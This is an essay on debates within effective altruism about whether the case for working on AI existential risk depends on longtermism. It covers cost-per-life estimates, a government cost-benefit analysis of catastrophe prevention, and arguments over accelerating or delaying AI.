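In 2022 several writers argued that the movement should stop introducing AI risk through the far future. Nanda's *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* reduced the case to two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime (his own estimate was 10–20%), and that engineered or natural disease has at least a 0.1% chance. He thought either claim could justify a career spent on that risk, and that debates about future generations gave newcomers more chances to disengage.

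Alexander (2022) argued more bluntly, in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know", since one forecast put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. He saw no reason to start by asking people how much they valued their descendants in the year 30,000. The journalist Matthew Yglesias agreed that summer, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, that the risks seemed worth curbing even without any grand philosophy.

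Alexander also claimed that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree about what to do. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse saves about 7,000 present lives in expectation, and GiveWell's charities could save that many for some $30 million. A longtermist might pay more than that for the same chance, while a short-termist would not. But Alexander doubted that anyone would face this choice, because $30 million could surely buy a much larger reduction in risk.

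Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasting, was not so sure. Paying $30 million for one in a million is the same rate as paying $3 billion for one in 10,000. One proposal for a fund had suggested paying between $100 million and $1 billion for a reduction of that size, so Alexander's supposedly absurd price was only three times the top of the range. (A commenter noticed that the range was itself a proposal about what to pay, and no evidence that anyone was selling.)

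Lifland also objected that Nanda had given the size of the dangers without asking how easily anyone could reduce them. Lifland's rough estimates of the cost of saving one present life, or doing equivalent good, were $375 for AI, $450 for animal welfare, $1,000 for pandemics, $1,250 for nuclear war and $4,500 for global health. The AI figure assumed that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk. AI ranked first, but the errors in the estimates could easily be larger than its lead. Someone who gave chickens a little more weight would rank animal welfare first, and might also have to consider that human extinction would end factory farming.

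Todd wrote in the comments that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk might do a great deal. But he expected the world to spend at least tens of billions over the following decades, and he guessed that additional money would by then achieve 10 to 100 times less. That would raise Lifland's figure for AI to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, and nets save a life for less over most of that range. Todd thought that making existential risk the top priority probably required valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one.

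The movement's main funder had similar doubts. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, wrote on Twitter that an advantage of 4 to 20 times didn't seem like a "slam dunk". Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, thought work on AI was substantially less tractable than Lifland had assumed, and that it might beat bed nets only if future people were counted. So in 2022 the case from present lives looked strong enough to put AI among the best causes, but some of the people deciding on the grants didn't think it put AI clearly first.

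### What a government would pay

Governments routinely pay far more than $5,000 to save a life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in the 2025 Oxford collection on longtermism, Shulman and Thornley apply the standard test for American safety rules to global catastrophes, which they define as those that kill at least five billion people. Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war combine to about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade. On these figures, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

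They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the benefits exceed the cost even if people born later are not counted.

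The package would stop passing if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. To support their figure of 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to picture a vast number of worlds like this one and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar, and their own best estimate is five times higher, but the figure still rests on intuition. The calculation is also weak evidence about AI spending on its own, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost and most of the money goes on defences against pandemics.

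The result also doesn't carry over to donors. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least five million people worldwide, at up to $80,000 each, or 16 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. A government that will spend millions to save one citizen should readily pay that, but a philanthropist free to give anywhere has better options, unless the best parts of the package are much cheaper than the average, as Shulman and Thornley expect.

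### What the far future still changes

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think it is the wrong basis for public policy. A government that regarded the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. They also think the extra spending would achieve little, because the best measures already pass the ordinary cost-benefit test and further ones would partly address the same risks. Suppose that an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending civilisation. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape would reduce the total by half a percentage point, and so would an early-warning system that halves the chance of an escaped disease ending civilisation. Once either is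 in place, adding the other removes only a quarter of a point.

The choice of which dangers to work on changes more. On Ord's figures, a 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed five billion people means 250 million expected deaths this century. The figure for an AI catastrophe that killed everyone is 800 million, about three times as many. But Ord rates AI as 100 times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares only about the living should therefore spend much more on preventing nuclear war, relative to AI, than a longtermist would. They would also have little interest in refuges, which would save few of today's people. Shulman and Thornley would rely on the public's generosity to fund refuges. If each American gave $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion.

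The sharpest disagreement is over how fast to build advanced AI. Suppose a safe superintelligence would save everyone from disease and old age. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. For people alive today, a year's delay is then worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. "Astronomical Waste" implies that a cut of one ten-millionth of a percentage point would justify the same delay.

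Bostrom argues that for people now alive, building superintelligence is like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill them. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) favors speeding AI up because it could bring medicine and prosperity to billions of people, and points out that hardly anyone considers the next billion years when making other decisions. MacAskill anticipated this kind of argument in a 2022 reply to Alexander. He warned that people who learned of AI's importance but didn't care about the long term might notice how much they personally stood to gain, judge the danger small by comparison, and become accelerationists.

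Concern for people alive today can also be a reason to oppose speeding up AI. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push for speed abhorrent, partly for his own sake, since he is 58 and would like to reach 65. If he is right that a rushed superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and that a few years' work could make it much safer, delay easily passes the 0.75-point test. Someone who counts only people alive today would need evidence for those claims before favoring delay, while a longtermist would need almost none.

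### One cause or two?

MacAskill called the agreement between the two outlooks "a very fragile state of affairs". He argued that if AI progress stalled, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would gradually leave, while longtermists would look for the next-best way to help the future. A reader replied that anyone who works on AI risk has to accept the arguments about AI anyway, so starting with longtermism only adds a step.

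Since then many people have dropped the step. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. In October 2025, MacAskill noted that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. Some of his colleagues were content to let the movement fade, and others wanted it to return to poverty and animals. He proposed that the movement take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, especially the parts that safety researchers tend to neglect. These include the character and welfare of AI systems, their legal rights, mass persuasion, coups by people who control AI, and the governance of space. He suggested that about 15% of members should work on these areas for now, rising to 30% or more.

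The items on MacAskill's list depend on the far future to very different degrees. A coup or a flood of machine-made propaganda would harm people now alive, and a critic of longtermism could fund work on either. Work on who should own other star systems is much harder to justify unless one cares about the people, or digital minds, who might one day live there. That work follows from the view in "Better Futures" that the quality of the future deserves as much attention as survival. The movement can defend its original concern with AI takeover without longtermism, but some of the work MacAskill wants it to add depends more on longtermism. Other longtermists are hesitantly moving the same way. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* finds solid reasons to shift some effort from AI takeover to the danger of a few people gaining extreme power, but doubts that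 the two risks are yet of similar size.

In June 2026, *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0* (Bouchard, 2026) proposed separate labels for the early movement, which fought poverty, and the later one, concerned with AI and the far future. A commenter suggested calling the halves "global health" and "longtermism". Bouchard replied that many advocates of AI safety are not longtermists. Someone who sees a 50% chance of superintelligence within a decade, and a 5% chance that it would then cause extinction, sees a 2.5% risk of extinction, or 200 million expected deaths. They need no view about the next thousand years to worry about that. Readers voted the post down, largely because of accusations it made on another subject, but nobody in the thread rebutted this point.

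Many people outside effective altruism now worry about AI. In 2022 MacAskill cited a survey in which AI ranked last among about ten risks that people wanted the government to prepare for. But most Americans in Politico's poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.
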